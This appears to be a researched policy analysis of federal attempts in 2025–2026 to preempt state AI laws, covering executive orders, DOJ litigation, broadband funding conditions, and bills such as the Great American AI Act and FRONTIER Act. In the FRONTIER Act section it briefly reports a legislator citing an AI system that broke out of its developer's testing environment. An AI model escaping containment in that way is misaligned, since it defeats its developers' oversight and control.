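In November, supporters of preemption in Congress tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year and that members therefore often use to carry measures that would struggle alone. The Byrd Rule does not apply to the bill, but senators can filibuster it, so it usually needs votes from both parties. Lawmakers left the preemption language out. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes that such attempts had met bipartisan criticism and resistance from some governors. This fits Nonnecke's prediction in July that pressure on the states could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy.

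McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) says the administration turned to executive action because of this failure. But according to DLA Piper, a draft order had already leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress considered preemption. The failure therefore probably explains when the order was issued better than why it was drafted. Some states had meanwhile kept legislating. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) points to the significant AI laws that California enacted in September and October.

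On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order can't void a state law by itself, so it assigns tasks to federal officials.

| Official or agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and identify laws for the task force | 11 March 2026 |
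| Commerce Department | Make states with onerous laws ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| FCC | Begin to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce's list |

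Trump repeated the patchwork argument, emphasizing start-ups, and repeated the complaint that some states regulate beyond their borders. He added that state laws increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. His only example was Colorado's AI Act. He wrote that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, later urged Commerce to put particular laws on its list. According to Evans's office, they counted 145 AI-related laws that states had enacted in 2025, almost 50% more than the year before. That count is evidence of how active the states were, but not of what the laws cost. Langworthy also warned against letting China write the global rules.

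The order's funding provisions are much broader than the July plan's. The plan covered AI-related programmes, while the order covers broadband grants and directs every agency to consider attaching conditions to its other discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting law might keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted, which would in effect be a moratorium.

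Trump's order also dropped the limits that Nonnecke had left out of her summary. Commerce can list a state law because it conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, even if the law does no harm to the programme that loses funding. Her remark about ideology describes the order well, though it was a stretch as a reading of the plan. She had named civil rights and transparency rules among those at risk. The only state law named in the order is a civil rights measure, and Commerce must look for laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information.

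The order's exemptions for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchase and use of AI apply only to the legislation that the president's advisers were to draft for Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from listing one.

No comment by Nonnecke on the order or the defence bill has turned up, and none of the three pieces on her ARI staff page discusses either.

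### The lawsuits

The Justice Department appears to have created the task force on time. The department referred S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) to a memo dated 9 January 2026 that established the task force.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the order suggests that the task force will rely on two main arguments. The first is that a state law violates the dormant commerce clause, which lets courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. The second is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. This argument looks weak for now because there are few federal AI rules for a state law to conflict with.

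The department made a different argument in its first case. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit on 24 April. It argued that the Act violates the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment because it requires companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome by race or sex but exempts discrimination meant to advance diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order.

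It is unclear whether the task force was involved. The department did not immediately answer when Axios asked (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, but says the intervention "could well be a product" of Trump's directive.

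Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, when Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still singled it out. The lawsuit may have contributed to the repeal, but efforts to amend and delay the Act had already begun before it was due to take effect on 30 June.

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a case. People can use the technology on pictures of children as well as adults, so the filing shows how little the child safety exemption restrains the department in court.

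The Justice Department announced a different AI task force in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement that involves AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The broadband money

Nonnecke warned about funding in July 2025, and much less has happened on funding than on lawsuits. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list of onerous state laws and still had not published it when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case that spring.

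The broadband notice was late too. After approving most states' plans for building networks, the government had about $20 billion of BEAD money left, and the order targeted these "non-deployment" funds. Arielle Roth, who runs the programme at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), told a House hearing on 30 June 2026 that she had made "no final decision" on the notice. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) also quotes Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, who replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Her objection has legal weight because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so an agency generally needs some basis in statute to impose conditions.

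In September NTIA opened a new round of grants for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) mentions no condition about AI laws. On 30 September six senators from both parties were still asking for guidance on the other uses of the money, as Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. Up to that point, no state appears to have lost these funds over an AI law while others received them, and states with no AI laws were also waiting.

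The administration has, however, used the same programme to displace state law in another field. Under a grant term called Condition 50, a state must stop enforcing its own broadband rules against any internet provider that receives BEAD money. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) explained that, if California accepted $1.42 billion, it would have to stop enforcing rules on net neutrality and low-income plans for 14 years. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported on 3 November that the state had taken the money and still wanted to enforce some of those rules. The dispute does not concern AI, but it makes Nonnecke's warning more credible because the administration was willing to impose this kind of condition and even a large, rich state accepted the money.

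The threat of losing funds may also discourage states from passing AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by the middle of the year. The article suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting, without dramatically reducing the number of laws. The 2025 count of 38 states is a poor comparison because it covers a full year. Some legislatures may also have held back for other reasons.

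## Liability and the preemption bills of 2026

Nonnecke's next known article after her review of the AI Action Plan is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The recent legal victories against Big Tech are promising*, written with Allie Maloney, a policy analyst at ARI. They argue that Congress should build on recent verdicts against Meta and YouTube, in cases over harm to children, by giving companies a legal duty to protect minors. The article is undated, but they probably wrote it in late March or April 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech* (2026) dates the verdicts to the week before 29 March, and Nonnecke and Maloney describe a Senate draft from that month as recent.

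### Design and content

Suppose the parents of a 13-year-old sue a video platform over a harmful video that another user posted. Their claim is about content, and the platform will invoke Section 230 and the First Amendment. If they sue instead because autoplay and constant notifications kept the child awake every night, whatever the videos showed, their claim is about design. They are treating the company as the maker of a defective product, and it can't defend itself simply by saying that someone else made the videos.

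The California plaintiff argued that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage harmful, prolonged use by minors, and cited internal research in which Meta had found bad effects on adolescents. The jury decided that Meta's design was negligent and a substantial factor in the harm. In New Mexico, the attorney general sued Meta, and the jury found that the company had failed to design adequate safeguards against grooming and sexual exploitation.

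Nonnecke and Maloney present the two cases as tests of product liability. Both cases focus on design, but that description fits the California case better than the New Mexico one, where the jury found a breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection statute.

The distinction is also hard to apply to recommendation algorithms, which are part of a product's design but work by selecting content. Some courts have treated recommendations as protected editorial decisions, while others have let design claims proceed. Chatbots raise another difficulty because the company's own model generates the text. Developers have argued that Section 230 still protects them when a model responds to a user's prompt. Courts have not uniformly accepted this argument, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* the judge allowed claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death to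 proceed.

### The duty of care

Nonnecke and Maloney argue against relying on the courts because later judges may rule differently or overturn the verdicts on appeal, and because lawsuits take years and begin only after someone has been hurt. They ask Congress to write "a clear duty of care" into law for both platforms and AI developers. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act contains such a duty, but the House version at the time did not. They also point out that medicines, cars and toys have national safety standards, while platforms face no mandatory testing before release.

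They are right that the verdicts are fragile. A jury verdict does not bind other courts, so the cases are weaker as precedent than the article suggests. But a duty of care would solve only part of the problem. It would establish that a company owes children reasonable care, but courts would still have to decide what that requires case by case, often years later. The standards for cars and toys, by contrast, specify in advance what a manufacturer must test. If Nonnecke wants that kind of protection, Congress would have to require testing as well.

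The article does not mention preemption. Nonnecke and Maloney cite a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn because it would create a duty of care for chatbot developers. The same draft would preempt conflicting state laws, as Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom explains in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. Nonnecke and Maloney also don't say whether states could go further than the federal duty they propose.

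### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026, days before the verdicts, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the legislative recommendations Trump had ordered in December. In it, the White House asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". According to MacKenzie, in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, an ARI press release, the framework also proposes a "sandbox" that would exempt AI companies from some federal regulations, and tools for parents to monitor how their children use AI. The White House urges Congress not to create new "open-ended" liability for the industry over harm to children.

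Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the framework "Mad Max for the AI industry". His main objection was that Congress would remove state rules while also declining to create new liability for harm to children. No comment by Nonnecke on the framework has been found, but her request for a new duty on AI developers at least partly conflicts with it.

How much the two conflict depends on what "open-ended" means. A developer can reasonably complain if it can't tell in advance what a jury will call unsafe. A statute that listed specific precautions might address that complaint, but one that only imposed a general duty of care probably would not.

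Carson's statement that the framework recommends "banning state laws on AI" is too broad, because the recommendation covers only laws that impose undue burdens. But "undue" is no easier to define than "burdensome" was in the 2025 plan. MacKenzie also says that the White House wants existing child privacy protections and general laws to apply to AI. So a negligence suit like the one in California might survive, though he describes the framework as shielding companies from liability under state and federal law.

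### The Great American AI Act

The White House had made recommendations, but Congress still had to write a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Members circulate such drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill.

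Most of the bill's 45 sections cover matters that have little to do with preemption, such as AI education and labour market data. The safety rules apply to "frontier" developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). These companies would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a safety report before releasing a new model, and report serious incidents to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would check their work, and each violation could cost a company $1 million. CAISI would leave NIST, gain $100 million a year in authorised funding and have the power to write binding rules for the audits.

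In exchange, the draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people distribute, offer or use AI products. This roughly matches the split between the national market for models and their local use.

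The sponsors presented the draft as a way to protect both the public and American leadership in AI. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), Obernolte called the draft a step towards a clear federal framework that would promote innovation and protect Americans from emerging risks. Trahan's support was more surprising, since she had long favoured stronger oversight of AI. She wrote that she decided to back the bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. The three-year limit was a large concession for Obernolte, who had supported the ten-year moratorium in 2025.

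### A chatbot law on the line

*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, an unsigned briefing paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that development and deployment can't be separated. It supports this with state laws such as those that forbid companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

On its face, the law regulates deployment, because it applies to whoever offers the chatbot. Suppose that company is a small app maker that rents its model from a large developer. It can refuse accounts to minors, instruct the model to avoid the subject, or add a filter that blocks dangerous replies, but it can't retrain the model. ARI argues that retraining is "the only way to comply". If so, the law in effect regulates how the developer builds its model, which is the kind of regulation that Congress would preempt.

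ARI's claim is too strong as a general rule. An app maker with a good filter could satisfy a law that requires reasonable precautions. But if a law forbids the chatbot from ever encouraging self-harm, a filter that fails once in 10,000 conversations violates it, and the app maker may be unable to comply without the developer's help. Two laws with the same purpose could therefore be treated differently.

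A court would also have to decide how closely to look at a law's effects. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He expects courts to consider a state law's practical effects as well as its text. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs treated inhumanely. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the sales ban worked as a command to them. A company could similarly argue that a ban on offering a certain chatbot is a command to the people who train it.

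If the bill passed, companies could have the chatbot laws struck down by using ARI's own argument that only developers can make chatbots safe.

Bullock applies his reading to the main state laws as follows.

| State law | What it regulates | Would the draft preempt it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Transparency about catastrophic risks, and audits in Illinois | Yes, even on a narrow reading |
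| California's AB 2013 | Disclosure of training data | Almost certainly |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Includes bans on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly |
| Colorado's SB 189 | The narrower replacement for the state's AI Act | Almost certainly |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Some uses of personal data in decisions about people | Almost certainly, for certain rules |
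| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Child safety in chatbots | Unclear |

The California privacy rules come from an agency whose board Nonnecke sat on until around the end of 2025. Bullock and ARI both say the federal draft would not leave Illinois's law in place, contrary to a *Washington Examiner* report. Their reading is more plausible because the law regulates the developers of the largest models on much the same subjects as the draft.

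### ARI's case against the draft

MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, quotes Carson as saying that the draft would turn today's floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", and that tying state lawmakers' hands would be "a generational mistake". MacKenzie also reports that ARI campaigned in Trahan's home state, running advertisements and joining other groups in gathering thousands of petitions.

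"Ceiling" is accurate for catastrophic risk, where federal rules would replace state ones. The draft has no federal rules on child safety, so preempting a state law there would leave a gap for three years. For child safety laws, the draft is closer to the 2025 moratorium, although it would preempt far fewer of them.

ARI's best argument is that states could lose access to evidence. When an employer's AI tool rejects more women than men, the developer that trained it often has the records that could explain why. A state that can regulate only the employer may never see them. General civil rights laws would still apply, but a worker may struggle to prove a claim under them without those records.

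Other parts of the briefing are weaker. ARI says that deployers have no access to a model's weights, but anyone can download and retrain open-weight models. It also says that the bill contains "no substantive requirements for model safety", although the draft requires audits, safety reports and incident reporting. ARI is still right that the draft does not clearly oblige anyone to make a model safer. Bullock, who likes the federal rules, concedes that a company might be able to hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the auditor's advice.

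In June, ARI released a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers, from both parties and 42 states, opposed the preemption clause. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes their prediction that the industry would use the clause in court against laws that Congress had not meant to preempt. That seems likely, given how uncertain the meaning of "specifically regulating" is.

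Other opponents had different reasons. Two union presidents called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry, while the trade group NetChoice feared that audits would expose developers' trade secrets. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter".

### Bullock's view

Bullock opposes the draft as written, though he calls its safety rules the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone has proposed. He thinks they would do more than the state laws they would replace.

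Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but the AI company chooses and pays them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules against this. Under the federal draft, CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's licence. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework so general that it reveals little, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents.

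He still judges the draft net-negative, mainly because it would stop many of the stronger laws he expects states to pass between 2027 and 2029 as models become more capable. Congress has also found it much harder than states to pass AI laws, so he fears that a decent framework from 2026 would stay in place long after it became inadequate. The draft has a three-year limit, but temporary preemption can last. Congress kept extending its 1998 ban on internet access taxes and made it permanent in 2016.

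Bullock's judgement depends on a forecast of how good future state laws will be, and a reader who expects mostly poor ones could accept all his legal analysis and still support the draft. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects. He also warns ARI's side against simply blocking the bill. In June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and Bullock thinks officials will keep improvising like this until Congress gives them a proper legal process.

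### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The sponsors moved towards Bullock's compromise within weeks. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of the June draft into a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the act sets a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

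According to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, states could not add obligations for developers on those three subjects but could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and enforce general laws. If the summary is right, most of ARI's examples, including the chatbot law, no longer apply, but the federal rules would still override the state laws on frontier models. No response by Nonnecke to the bill has turned up.

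The bills moved slowly through Congress. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. On 17 September, Saxena reported that none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

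Democrats will then control both chambers, which they won in the November elections. This probably makes the broad June draft less likely to pass. House Democrats' AI commission had said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and one of its co-chairs, Valerie Foushee, rejected any attempt to preempt state laws. The narrower bill has a better chance because three Democrats sponsored it and it leaves most state laws in place.

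President Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the threat of a veto should push Democrats towards lighter rules. It also lets Trump insist on preemption in exchange for his signature, while Democrats can refuse to pass preemption without real safety requirements. Such a deal would look a lot like the FRONTIER Act. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, likewise expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

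No comment by Nonnecke on the June draft or the new Congress has turned up either. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws, and opponents were contesting the administration's attempts to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had opposed every federal preemption move since the December 2025 order.
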